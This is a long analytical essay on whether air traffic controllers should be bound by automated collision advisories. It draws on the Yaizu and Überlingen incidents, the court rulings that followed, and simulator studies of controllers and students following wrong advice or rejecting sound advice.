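The trainee had meant to tell the DC-10 to descend. The court considered this the best instruction, and it matched the advisory TCAS issued a few seconds later. But the trainee said the 747's flight number by mistake, and neither controller noticed the error when the 747's crew read the instruction back. The controllers' display showed both aircraft and their heights but no TCAS information. The first report of an advisory came from the DC-10's crew at 15:55:21, ten seconds after the aircraft had passed each other. Until then, the controllers were trying to resolve the conflict without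 knowing that TCAS had given the crews other instructions.

The 747's captain heard the advisory to climb but had reasons to disobey it. He could see the DC-10, he had already reduced power to descend, and he feared that raising the nose in thin air would stall the aircraft. He also thought the controller meant him to pass underneath, and didn't know whether the DC-10 had a working TCAS. The court found no real danger of a stall, but said that crews had not received enough information about the aircraft's performance to know this. According to the ACAS II Bulletin, if the captain had followed the first advisory, the 747 would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest approach, well above the descending DC-10.

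Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan might have prevented a collision if both crews had followed it. The controllers' lawyers argued that if the DC-10 had stayed level, the 747 would have passed about 1,000 feet below it. That was only half the minimum vertical separation at that height in 2001, but far more than the actual gap. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. This is good evidence that one order should take priority over the other. One reason to put TCAS first was that it had already given both crews compatible instructions.

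### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The Japanese commission completed its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after a similar conflict between instructions had ended in a collision. Fullbrook (2002) reported that the commission's investigators wanted international rules to give TCAS precedence over controllers.

A Russian Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were crossing southern Germany at 36,000 feet at night. A controller in Zurich was handling both. The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives the timings in Universal Time. At 21:34:42, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic.

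That instruction took almost eight seconds to speak, and as it ended, at 21:34:56, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to push the nose down. Its copilot, who had no official function on the flight, pointed out the advisory to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too.

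The Tupolev's crew had not acknowledged the instruction, so the controller repeated it at 21:35:03, and they answered. The controller added that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* suggests that this error may have made the crew suspect a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing. A crew that believes TCAS is missing an aircraft has a reason to distrust its advisory, even if they accept that TCAS should normally come first.

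At 21:35:10, TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster. The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich at 21:35:19. Five seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller's display did not show the TCAS advisories, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. Maintenance on the radar system had removed the visual conflict alert that night. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice the BFU found managers had tolerated for years. The investigators concluded that air traffic control had noticed the conflict too late, and that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

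At both Yaizu and Überlingen, the controller began the instruction about seven seconds before TCAS issued the first advisory, so the crews were already obeying it when the advisory contradicted it. A priority rule has to work even when following it means abandoning a manoeuvre that has begun.

### Controllers and managers in court

The Japanese regulator cut the Yaizu supervisor's pay by 10 per cent and reprimanded the trainee, according to SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*. Prosecutors then charged both with professional negligence resulting in injury. They did not pursue a case against the 747's captain, for lack of evidence.

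In 2006 the Tokyo District Court acquitted the controllers. *Controllers acquitted in 01 near miss* (The Japan Times, 2006) reported that the court held they could not have foreseen the accident and that the mistaken flight number had not caused it. The Tokyo High Court convicted them in April 2008 and gave the supervisor a suspended prison sentence of 18 months and the trainee one of 12 months. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010, by four judges to one.

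The majority reasoned that the controllers had seen the conflict alert and knew in general how TCAS worked. They could therefore have foreseen that it would tell the DC-10 to descend, so it was very dangerous to send the 747 down as well. The captain's decision to keep descending did not break the chain of causation, because no rule gave either order priority and the controller's instruction had strongly influenced him. The judges accepted that the lack of such a rule had contributed to the event and that the controllers should not bear all the responsibility, but they did not think this made the controllers innocent.

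Justice Ryuko Sakurai dissented. The controllers could not see when TCAS issued an advisory or what it was, and learned of the advisories only afterwards. She thought they could not have expected a crew to disobey TCAS, because doing so is extremely dangerous. She also regarded the captain's decision as his own, and as the result of a lack of information and training that the authorities and the airline should have provided. In *ニアミス事故控訴審判決に対する見解と今後の活動* (2008), the Japanese aviation safety group 航空安全推進連絡会議 had protested against the High Court's ruling on related grounds, arguing that nobody in aviation could understand how a controller was supposed to foresee advisories that, on the court's own reasoning, pilots could not foresee.

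The dissent is more persuasive on foreseeability. A controller who knows that TCAS will give two aircraft opposite orders also has a reason to expect them to separate. But the trainee's slip was an error in the controller's basic task, and would have been one even under a priority rule. Such a rule would have helped the defence on causation, because the captain would have been breaking a clear rule rather than choosing between two orders when it was unclear which took priority.

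The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (2010) reported that both controllers lost their jobs once the sentences were final, and described them as the first controllers to be held criminally responsible for a near collision. Critics quoted in ATC Network's *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction* objected that punishing people who had intended no wrong went against just culture. One of the majority judges had already rejected a similar argument, saying he doubted that the public would accept leaving such conduct unpunished to help accident investigators.

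In 2007 a district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four managers of Skyguide, the air traffic control provider, of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. Three received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine, and the court acquitted four other employees. The controller never stood trial because a man had killed him in February 2004 in an apparent act of revenge, according to doc.surf's *2002 Uberlingen mid air collision*. A rule protecting anyone who follows the automated advisory would not excuse managers for leaving one controller to work alone.

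### The TCAS rule for pilots and controllers

ICAO's revised procedures require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The ACAS II Bulletin adds that they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and must follow the advisory even if they believe they can see the other aircraft. The exception is an advisory that would clearly endanger their own aircraft, for instance by taking it into high ground.

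A controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft when it leaves its clearance to follow the advisory, or when the pilot reports the advisory. *ACAS RA Downlink Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hilburn, 2007) explains that after the pilots hear "clear of conflict" in the cockpit, they must still report that they are returning to their clearance, and the controller must acknowledge this, before responsibility resumes. Alternatively, the controller can issue a new clearance, and responsibility resumes when the pilots acknowledge it.

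Lawyers for EUROCONTROL and the German provider DFS argue in the two organisations' *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* that "responsibility" has a legal meaning here, so a controller cannot be liable for failing to separate the aircraft during this period. They find the rule less clear about other traffic. It also covers aircraft that the TCAS manoeuvre directly affects, which might mean only those with their own advisories or every aircraft in the way. The wider reading would protect the controller more, but could briefly leave several aircraft with no one separating them.

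This protection would have done little for the Yaizu trainee, who finished the mistaken instruction two seconds before the first advisory. It is also difficult to apply to Überlingen. By the time the controller repeated the instruction to descend, the Boeing had started to leave its level, so the controller's responsibility for separating it may already have ended. But the controller had no report of this and had good reason to keep trying, so the protection would have been of limited use.

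One remedy is to send TCAS advisories automatically to the controller's display, as the Japanese investigators recommended. Hilburn examined this idea with one licensed controller in a half-day session. Displaying the advisory would help the controller find the aircraft involved more quickly, but it could cause confusion, because the controller might give up authority on seeing it even though the rules still required a pilot's report. The analysis identifies possible errors, but a single interview cannot show how often they would occur.

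### How often pilots comply

A binding rule achieves little if people disobey it. The National Research Council's figure of 30 to 50 per cent non-compliance dates from the 1990s, before the priority rule was made clearer and the software was improved, so it is not an estimate of non-compliance today.

The older figure does show why partial compliance is a problem for a system that coordinates two crews. If each crew follows its advisory correctly with probability q, independently of the other, the probability that exactly one does so is 2q(1 − q).

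| Each crew complies | Both comply | Exactly one complies | Neither complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |

The first two rows correspond to the range of compliance in the 1990s. Raising compliance from 50 to 70 per cent nearly doubles the share of encounters in which both crews comply, but still leaves 42 per cent of all encounters with only one crew complying. Not every such mismatch is dangerous, since the second crew may stay level. But TCAS calculates its advisories on the assumption that both crews will obey, and the Council warned that a bad situation could become worse if only one does.

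Software can reduce this danger. The version on both aircraft at Yaizu could not reverse its advice once the 747 had descended. The next version could, but not while two aircraft were climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other. According to SKYbrary, this restriction prevented a reversal at Überlingen. The current version, 7.1, removes it. The defects alleged in the Spanish cases against the manufacturers also included problems with reversal.

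Ranking TCAS above the controller solves only part of the compliance problem. The National Research Council noted that pilots who ignored an advisory did so to follow a controller's instruction in only a minority of cases. It considered mistrust caused by false and unnecessary advisories the most critical issue. A provider that made ground advisories binding would face the same problem if controllers had learned to distrust them.

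### Applying the model to ground advisories

The coordination argument mostly fails for a ground advisory. TCAS has to coordinate two crews, but one controller usually handles both aircraft. If that controller rejects a right turn for aircraft A and slows it down instead, nobody else is directing aircraft B according to the rejected plan. The override may still be a bad decision, but it does not produce the kind of mismatch that occurred at Yaizu.

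A binding rule would be easier to defend, however, when someone else is already relying on the plan. A and B may be in different sectors, with two controllers each about to instruct one aircraft. Or the software may already have sent B an instruction automatically, and a controller who then instructs A without taking that into account could undo the solution.

A binding rule can be justified even when there are many valid solutions. Traffic rules make everyone drive on the same side of the road, although either side would do, because drivers have to match each other. But a single controller choosing between a turn, a climb and a change of speed has nobody to match, so a binding rule adds little when several of these are safe. If the software prefers one because it saves fuel, the rule would only enforce that preference.

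The controller's extra knowledge is a stronger objection, but its strength depends on how much time is left. The captain at Yaizu could see the DC-10, which gave him information TCAS lacked, but the investigators found that pilots at that height and speed can't reliably judge another aircraft's motion by eye until it is very close. Extra information counts against a binding rule only if people can use it to decide better in the time they have. A controller with eight minutes left can check whether a third aircraft will level off or ask a pilot about a storm, but with 30 seconds left may have only a suspicion.

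Regulators could make advisories binding and allow exceptions for what the controller knows. Japan Airlines had a similar rule in 2001. Its crews had to follow a TCAS advisory immediately unless the captain judged it dangerous, and the captain of the 747 wrongly judged that it was. ICAO can keep its exception for TCAS narrow because few things make a brief climb or descent clearly dangerous. A turn that software proposes eight minutes ahead might be unsuitable because of weather, other traffic, a pilot's request or an equipment failure. The exception would have to cover all of these, and after a loss of separation an investigator would again have to decide whether the controller's reason was good enough. A binding rule for early advisories would therefore either force controllers to carry out manoeuvres they know are wrong or, with exceptions, bring back the dilemma it was meant to remove.

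This objection is weaker once the conflict alert has sounded. Suppose it sounds two minutes before the closest approach of A and B. They will lose separation in 98 seconds, and climbing 1,000 feet takes about 60. That leaves 38 seconds for the controller to assess the pair and issue an instruction, and for the pilot to read it back and start the climb. A controller who spends half a minute comparing solutions will probably be too late. If the software can offer a climb it has checked against other traffic, there is a reasonable case for requiring the controller to issue it unless it is obviously dangerous.

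Such an order would have to expire before TCAS intervenes, which Hilburn puts at roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Otherwise a crew might again hear "descend" from the ground and "climb" in the cockpit. The controller would also have to speak the instruction, so the rule would not prevent a slip like the one at Yaizu, where the trainee chose the right manoeuvre but misspoke. Software could send the order directly to the aircraft, but a controller might then have no chance to stop a bad one.

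A wrong order from a ground tool is also harder to catch than one from TCAS, which exchanges signals directly with the other aircraft. The ground tool shares much of its radar and flight plan data with the controller's display, so one fault can corrupt both. A provider that makes the tool's orders compulsory should accept responsibility when they are wrong, because the controller could not lawfully refuse them. The provider should also have evidence that the rule would reduce losses of separation. For example, it could replay recordings of conflicts that controllers noticed late, and compare the manoeuvres they chose with those the software would have ordered at the same moment.

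## Experiments on following wrong advice

Comparing controllers' manoeuvres with the software's in this way would help to answer one of four factual questions that divide the four views:

1. When a controller and a tool disagree, which is more often right? A binding rule makes sense only if it is the tool.
2. Can the controller tell in the time available whether the advice is wrong? The case for holding the controller answerable assumes so.
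3. Do past false alerts excuse a controller who ignores a new one? If they do, more of the responsibility moves to the people who designed or bought the tool.
4. Does the prospect of blame change what controllers decide? If it doesn't, protecting a reasoned override is fairer to controllers but makes nobody safer.

Researchers have studied the first two questions mainly in simulators. Some experiments give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it, while others give sound advice and count how often people reject it. The experiments with wrong advice show how well the right to override protects against bad advice. If controllers catch most of it, penalizing them for overriding does real damage, but if they rarely notice it, the right is a weaker safeguard than its defenders suppose.

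### How to measure the harm

A controller who follows wrong advice into a loss of separation might have made the same mistake without it, because unaided people also misjudge crossings. *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* describes studies in which students, as well as licensed and trainee controllers, often reported conflicts between aircraft that would have passed far apart, especially when the paths converged at a small angle.

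The harm from relying on a tool is therefore the share of problems people solve without it, minus the share they solve when it gives them wrong advice. The problems have to be the same in both cases, because the ones on which a tool fails may be unusually easy or hard for people. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, an experiment whose participants were not controllers, people working without an aid were right 84 per cent of the time overall, but 97 per cent of the time on the six events where the aid gave other participants wrong information. If the aided group had scored 84 per cent on those six events, comparing that score with the unaided group's overall figure would have shown no harm, when the real harm would have been 13 percentage points.

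### Students judging a crossing like A and B

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, made the comparison properly, though with students and members of the public instead of controllers. Each of the 24 participants made 2,400 decisions over two sessions, half of them with an aid. Each time, two aircraft flew at 37,000 feet towards a right-angled crossing, much as A and B do at 35,000 feet, and the participant had eight seconds to decide whether the aircraft would come within 5 miles of each other.

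The aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside each aircraft but proposed no manoeuvre. The label was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in every ten, and participants knew it could be wrong. The researchers gave them crossings with the same speeds and distances in the unaided blocks, which allows a direct comparison.

| Label | Correct with the aid | Correct on matching crossings without it | Time for a correct answer, with and without the aid |
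|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s and 2.03 s |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s and 2.02 s |

For every 100 crossings with wrong labels, participants gave the wrong answer on about 27. They would have got about 11 of those wrong anyway, so reliance on the labels accounts for the other 16. This matters for blame as well as design, because someone who follows wrong advice may have made the same mistake without it. In this experiment, that was probably true of about four in ten such mistakes.

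The participants made these errors even though the pay scheme discouraged them. Accepting a wrong label cost them nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting a correct one. They knew from the instructions that the difference was substantial, but not the exact ratio. Under the accountability asymmetry, by contrast, wrongly rejecting advice brings more blame than wrongly accepting it, so a controller who expects blame for an override would have less reason to resist wrong advice than these students had. Testing whether accountability can correct automation bias would require experiments that vary accountability itself.

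The aid still helped on balance, because right labels were nine times as common as wrong ones. Participants were correct on about 92 per cent of aided crossings, compared with 89 per cent of unaided ones. This was also slightly better than the 90 per cent they would have scored by always following the aid. If right and wrong labels kept the same effects, the aid would do more good than harm as long as it was right more than 76 per cent of the time. Those effects would probably change, though, because people tend to give less weight to an aid that often fails.

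The participants who gained most from right labels also tended to lose most from wrong ones (correlation 0.79). An employer who urges controllers to use a tool more should expect both effects to increase.

Some features of the task limit what an air traffic service can learn from it. The crossings were clear-cut, since conflicting pairs would have passed within 1.5 miles of each other and the others at 8.5 to 10 miles. None of the pairs resembled A and B, which were on course to pass 2.8 miles apart. The accuracy figures also combine missed conflicts with false alarms, although a missed conflict is far more dangerous. Participants had only 40 practice trials.

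### Who is right when they disagree

The same figures allow a rough estimate of who is more often right when a person and the aid disagree. Strickland and colleagues chose the aid's errors at random, so they were unrelated to which crossings people found difficult. On 1,000 crossings, an unaided person would be right where the aid was wrong about 89 times (0.89 × 0.10), and wrong where the aid was right about 99 times (0.11 × 0.90). Their answers would therefore differ about 188 times, and the aid would be right in 53 per cent of those cases. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability.

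| Aid is right | Disagreements in 1,000 crossings | Share in which the aid is right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 305 | 27% |
| 90% | 188 | 53% |
| 95% | 149 | 70% |
| 99% | 118 | 92% |

A fairly small improvement in the aid therefore greatly changes when a person should override it. They should usually trust their own judgement over the 75 per cent aid, but overriding the 99 per cent aid is usually a mistake unless they have information that the aid lacks, such as a pilot's request to avoid a storm.

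Real tools don't fail at random, though. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which studied advice on avoiding collisions between ships, made its software err more often on harder problems because this seemed highly plausible for real automation. If people find the same problems hard, the person and the tool will often be wrong together. Suppose the 95 per cent aid and the person are both wrong on 30 of the 1,000 crossings. The aid alone is then wrong on 20, and the person alone on 80, so the aid is right in 80 per cent of disagreements instead of 70. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following whichever is more accurate when the two disagree. But on the 30 crossings where both are wrong, they agree, so nobody notices the mistake.

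### Studies with working controllers

The most direct evidence suggests that an inaccurate aid can mislead even experienced controllers. Researchers gave experienced controllers a conflict aid in simulated "free flight", in which pilots choose their own routes. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they detected a particular conflict better without it. This comparison shows harm from relying on the aid, but it covers only one conflict, so it cannot show how often controllers would miss others.

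Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that controllers did significantly worse at their main task when the automation was imperfect. There was a slight tendency for missed conflicts to harm performance more than false alarms did. This may be because a false alarm at least draws the controller's attention to a pair of aircraft, whereas a miss gives no cue. The controllers felt more confident of managing without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they had apparently noticed that it was faulty, but their performance still dropped. The drop alone does not show that they would have done better with no automation.

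The FAA tried to find out how reliable a conflict probe (the American name for software that looks for conflicts several minutes ahead) has to be. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, had eight certified controllers work alone through twelve 50-minute runs of busy high-altitude traffic. They planned to vary the probe's reliability from run to run, but set-up errors kept the relevant settings the same throughout, so the experiment can't identify a minimum reliability. The researchers concentrated on six runs that had gone mostly as intended.

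In some runs the probe's alerts appeared on the main radar display. In others they appeared only on the display meant for an assisting controller, where the participants did not use them, so these runs were close to having no probe. With alerts on the radar display, the average time between a poor altitude clearance and its correction fell by more than half, even though the probe was less reliable than the one already in service. But observers standing behind the controllers rated them as less aware of the traffic, because the controllers were reacting to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves.

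The FAA has noted that its conflict probe can look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on the analysis. Suppose a probe examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 100 are in conflict. If it finds 90 of the conflicts and wrongly flags another 90 pairs, it has classified 99 per cent of the pairs correctly, but half of the alerts shown to the controller are false.

These experiments all tested warnings. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) tested advisories, so it comes closest to the kind of override discussed here. Its 24 participants, whom the paper does not identify as controllers, worked in either medium or heavy traffic. Each did the task without the tool, with reliable advisories, and with unreliable advisories that left either a short or a long time before a secondary conflict, similar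 to the case in which the software sends aircraft A towards a third aircraft.

This result is the most favourable to advisories in this group of studies. Participants resolved conflicts better and with less workload when they had the tool, even when its advisories were unreliable. They were no less aware of the situation. They trusted the unreliable tool less but depended on it just as much, and they performed no worse.

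Trapsilawati and colleagues' overall result does not contradict the finding that people miss particular conflicts when an aid fails. A tool can help on average and still do harm when it is wrong. Strickland's students, for example, lost 16 points when the labels were wrong but gained 3 points overall. An employer choosing a tool should look at the average, but an investigator examining one loss of separation after a bad advisory needs the figure for cases where the aid failed, which the overall result does not give.

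In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) had 20 professional controllers work through three eight-minute phases of heavy traffic, and analysed data from 17 of them. In the first phase, the controllers had advanced tools, including software that adjusted aircraft speeds to resolve conflicts. In the second, they had only the tools in ordinary use. In the third, the advanced tools returned with faults, and the software marked some conflicts as being dealt with when it had done nothing about them.

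This would have been a good test of overreliance, but the team wanted to measure mental states from brain activity and did not use missed conflicts to measure performance. It divided an expert's rating of each controller by the controller's own rating, then divided the result by the time the controller took to answer an on-screen question. By this formula, a controller whom the expert rated 4 would score twice as high by rating their own work 2 instead of 4. The faulty phase also always came last, so tiredness or practice could explain any change.

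### Advice taken as evidence

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for overreliance, which require different remedies. Strickland and colleagues think people treat advice as one more piece of evidence about the traffic. In their model, evidence for "conflict" and for "no conflict" builds up separately while the person studies the display, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the answer. The response time is the amount of evidence needed divided by the rate at which it builds up, plus the time taken to read the display and press a key.

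In the model, advice could speed up the answer it supports (excitation) or slow down the opposite answer (inhibition). The difference matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. A and B really are in conflict, and an answer needs 10 units of evidence. Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 5 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" at 3, so the correct answer arrives after 2 seconds, 1.3 seconds ahead of the wrong one.

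Suppose the aid now wrongly labels the pair "non-conflict". If the label slows the correct answer to 4 units a second, that answer arrives after 2.5 seconds and usually still wins. But its lead shrinks to 0.8 seconds, so it will lose more often because the rates vary between trials. If the label instead doubles the rate for "no conflict" to 6 units a second, the wrong answer arrives first, after 1.7 seconds, and the person has relied mostly on the label.

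The students' response times fit the slower pattern. Right labels did not speed up their correct answers, and wrong labels delayed correct answers by almost half a second. In the fitted model, the estimated inhibition was about 10 to 13 times its uncertainty, while the estimated excitation was only 2 to 3 times its uncertainty. So a wrong label made a real conflict harder to recognise, but the students still looked at the aircraft before answering.

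People may use an aid's advice differently when the aid is more accurate. *Automated decision aids* (2023) reports a similar experiment with aids that were right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Participants used the less accurate aid mainly as an adviser. With the more accurate one, they counted the advice directly towards the answer it supported, and those who did this more also trusted the aid more. Wrong advice affected their decisions more when it came from the more accurate aid.

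The stronger aid may still do less harm in total. It is wrong 50 times in 1,000 pieces of advice, compared with 250 for the weaker one, so each of its errors would have to mislead people more than five times as often for it to do more harm. But a controller using the stronger aid is less likely to catch an error than one who has learned to doubt a poor aid. The stronger aid's excellent record therefore counts against the charge that the controller was careless in following it, and an investigator would be wrong to cite that record as proof of carelessness.

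*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* provides the code other researchers need to test the model on their own data, and shows how to combine the model with another model of decision-making.

### Less checking

Another explanation is that people look less carefully at the traffic when they have a tool. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people seek out information depending on how valuable they expect it to be and how much time and effort it takes to get. Suppose a controller needs 20 seconds to check an advisory properly. If one advisory in ten is wrong, the controller finds an error every 200 seconds of checking, on average. If one in 200 is wrong, finding an error takes more than an hour of checking, while other aircraft also need attention.

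Checking less can therefore be sensible. Strickland and colleagues make a similar point about the word "misuse". Their definition covers anyone who accepts wrong advice, including a person who follows a tool that is right more often than they are. Following the tool can be the best policy available even though it sometimes fails.

The evidence that less checking causes harm is mixed. NASA tested an extreme form of reduced checking with eight retired controllers, who averaged about 25 years of experience. In one condition, the radar screen hid all traffic until the software found a conflict, so the controllers could not watch it beforehand. In the other, they found the conflicts themselves. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues reported in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* that the controllers issued a solution within 30 seconds in 49 per cent of cases when the software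 detected the conflict, and in 59 per cent when they detected it themselves.

That is only weak evidence that losing track of the traffic made the controllers do worse. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues left out the 20-minute runs and looked only at the hour-long ones, where the shares were almost equal, at 51 and 53 per cent. On average the controllers were quicker when the software found the conflicts, taking 45 seconds instead of 68, though with only eight people this could have been chance. They answered questions about the traffic just as accurately in both conditions, but about a second more slowly when the screen had been hiding it.

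The timing method could also have made controllers look faster than they were, because when they found a conflict themselves, the clock started only when they remembered to press a key. The study shows what happens when controllers stop watching, but because the software's detection was correct throughout, it doesn't show what they do with wrong advice.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students with software that sometimes failed. Half used software that resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. The other half used software that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided whether to act. Over 90 minutes, each version dealt with 24 conflicts and missed the same six.

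Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students with less automation, but they did not miss significantly more of them. That delay is a small part of the eight minutes available for A and B at the start, but once the conflict alert has sounded, it would use up about a third of the 38 seconds left for assessing the pair and starting a climb. The experiment had no group working without automation, so it can't show how many of these conflicts the students would have caught unaided.

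Students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict the software had missed for each point their trust in it rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, so less checking is probably not the whole explanation. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the students may have learned to predict when the software would fail. Rising trust had slowed students down in an earlier experiment by the same group, but that effect disappeared in this one. Workload was a clearer danger, because each extra point of workload made a student 1.75 times less likely to resolve the missed conflict.

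### Attention drawn elsewhere

A controller may also intend to check but be looking at something else. Parasuraman and Metzger (2005), in *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, expected this to happen with datalink, which lets controllers and pilots exchange text messages instead of speaking. In heavy traffic, reading and writing messages could take a controller's eyes off the radar and make conflicts harder to find. An advisory in a separate window might have the same effect.

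This is plausible, but the experiments give it little support so far. Rovira and Parasuraman found no differences in controllers' eye movements to freely manoeuvring aircraft. Of the proposed mechanisms, the data best support the idea that people take advice as evidence, partly because Strickland and colleagues tested it with only two aircraft on the screen and nothing else to do. Their participants had no reason to look elsewhere and could check all the traffic at a glance. A controller with a dozen other aircraft may be subject to all three mechanisms at once.

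The remedy depends on why the controller followed the wrong advice. If a controller looks at the traffic but gives the advice too much weight, showing the software's uncertainty might help. If the controller never looks at the traffic, they won't read a better explanation on the display either, and the employer would have to reduce the traffic or the number of advisories.

### Rare failures in short sessions

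Strickland's aid was wrong once in ten trials, and Griffiths's software failed on one conflict in five. Nobody would put tools that unreliable into service. If one in 1,000 of a real tool's advisories proposed a bad manoeuvre, a controller who received 20 advisories a shift would meet a bad one about every 50 shifts. By then, months of sound advice would have shaped the controller's expectations, an effect that an afternoon's experiment cannot reproduce.

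Frequent failures presumably keep participants alert, so laboratory results may understate how easily people miss a rare error. Strickland's students also received a message after every wrong answer, whereas a controller who accepts a poor advisory usually gets no such feedback, because the aircraft may stay apart anyway. But students may rely on a tool because they have little skill, in which case the results would overstate the problem for professionals.

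If researchers make failures rare, each participant supplies very little data. Strickland and colleagues could precisely measure the effect because each student saw 120 wrong labels. If eight controllers each meet one bad advisory and all of them catch it, the true rate of missing it could still be as high as 31 per cent. Planting more errors would not solve this, because controllers become suspicious after the first one.

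Short experiments can show that wrong advice causes errors people would not otherwise have made, and can help explain how, but they can't measure how often a working controller will follow a rare bad advisory.

### An experiment that would settle how much is too much

Comparing controllers who have a tool with controllers who have none shows whether the tool is worth having. It doesn't show whether people rely on it too much, since they might do better still with the same tool if they checked it more. To find that out, an experiment would need three groups of working controllers handling identical traffic over several months of simulator training:

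- One group would have no advisories.
- Another would see each advisory as soon as the software produced it.
- The last would see the advisory only after entering a solution of their own.

After weeks of sound advice, the software would propose one bad manoeuvre, such as a descent for A into the path of a third aircraft. The researchers would record where the controllers looked, what they did and whether the aircraft lost separation. They would also count losses of separation in all the other encounters. If the controllers who had to think first lost separation less often overall, including when thinking first used up time they needed, the controllers who saw the advisory immediately had relied on it too much. If the controllers who had to think first lost separation more often, accepting advice quickly was the better policy, even though it sometimes failed. Repeating the test with eight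 minutes, two minutes and one minute left would show where the answer changes.

The obstacle is recruiting enough controllers. Suppose 5 per cent of controllers who decide before seeing the bad advisory would follow it into a loss of separation, compared with 15 per cent of those who see it immediately. Researchers would need about 140 controllers in each of the three groups, or 420 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Borghini and colleagues had 20, and the FAA and NASA studies had eight each.

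## Experiments on rejecting sound advice

Sound advice is easier to study than wrong advice because researchers do not have to keep it rare. Every trial can provide data, so a few controllers can supply hundreds of decisions. The experiments help investigators interpret an override. The controller may have seen something that the software missed, such as a third aircraft climbing towards the proposed level, or may simply have preferred another solution. For example, a controller who slows an aircraft by 30 knots instead of turning it by 5 degrees may have found nothing wrong with the advised turn.

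Strategic conformance is how closely a tool's way of solving a conflict matches the individual controller's. If controllers reject sound advice only because it doesn't suit their style, they should almost never reject advice from a tool that copies them exactly.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst tested this with 16 controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland (Westin, *Strategic Conformance*, 2017). Twelve worked en-route traffic, three were finishing their training there, and one worked in a tower. They averaged only two and a half years of experience.

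In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, each built around one planned conflict. They saw every conflict four times but didn't recognize the repeats, because the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories. The controllers then came back and handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half used a colleague's different but safe solution. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

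| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average time to accept | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Average time to reject | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The controllers accepted 66 per cent of the proposals overall. They preferred their own solutions, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). But they rejected a quarter of the solutions they had chosen themselves about three weeks earlier, and reported afterwards that they had not recognised them as their own.

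Every proposal would have resolved the conflict, so all 175 rejections were of sound advice. If controllers reject a quarter of proposals even when these match their own style, that would account for 128 of the 175. Only the other 47, about 27 per cent of the rejections, would be due to the difference between the colleague's style and their own. This estimate assumes that a replay represented how the controller normally works.

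Heavier traffic raised acceptance of the proposals from 57 to 75 per cent. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate them. If so, acceptance in heavy traffic is weak evidence that the controller agreed, and overrides in light traffic may often reflect personal preference.

The set-up may have encouraged rejections. The researchers told the controllers that each proposal would work but might not be the best solution, and invited them to find one they preferred. Rejecting a proposal also carried no risk to anyone's career. The traffic was simpler than real traffic, with no wind and every aircraft at the same height, but it moved at four times normal speed, so a five-second decision took 20 seconds of flight time.

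### Why controllers disagreed with themselves

Controllers might reject sound advice because they solve the same conflict differently from one week to the next, distrust advice from a machine, or don't understand what the display proposes. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined all three possibilities in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees.

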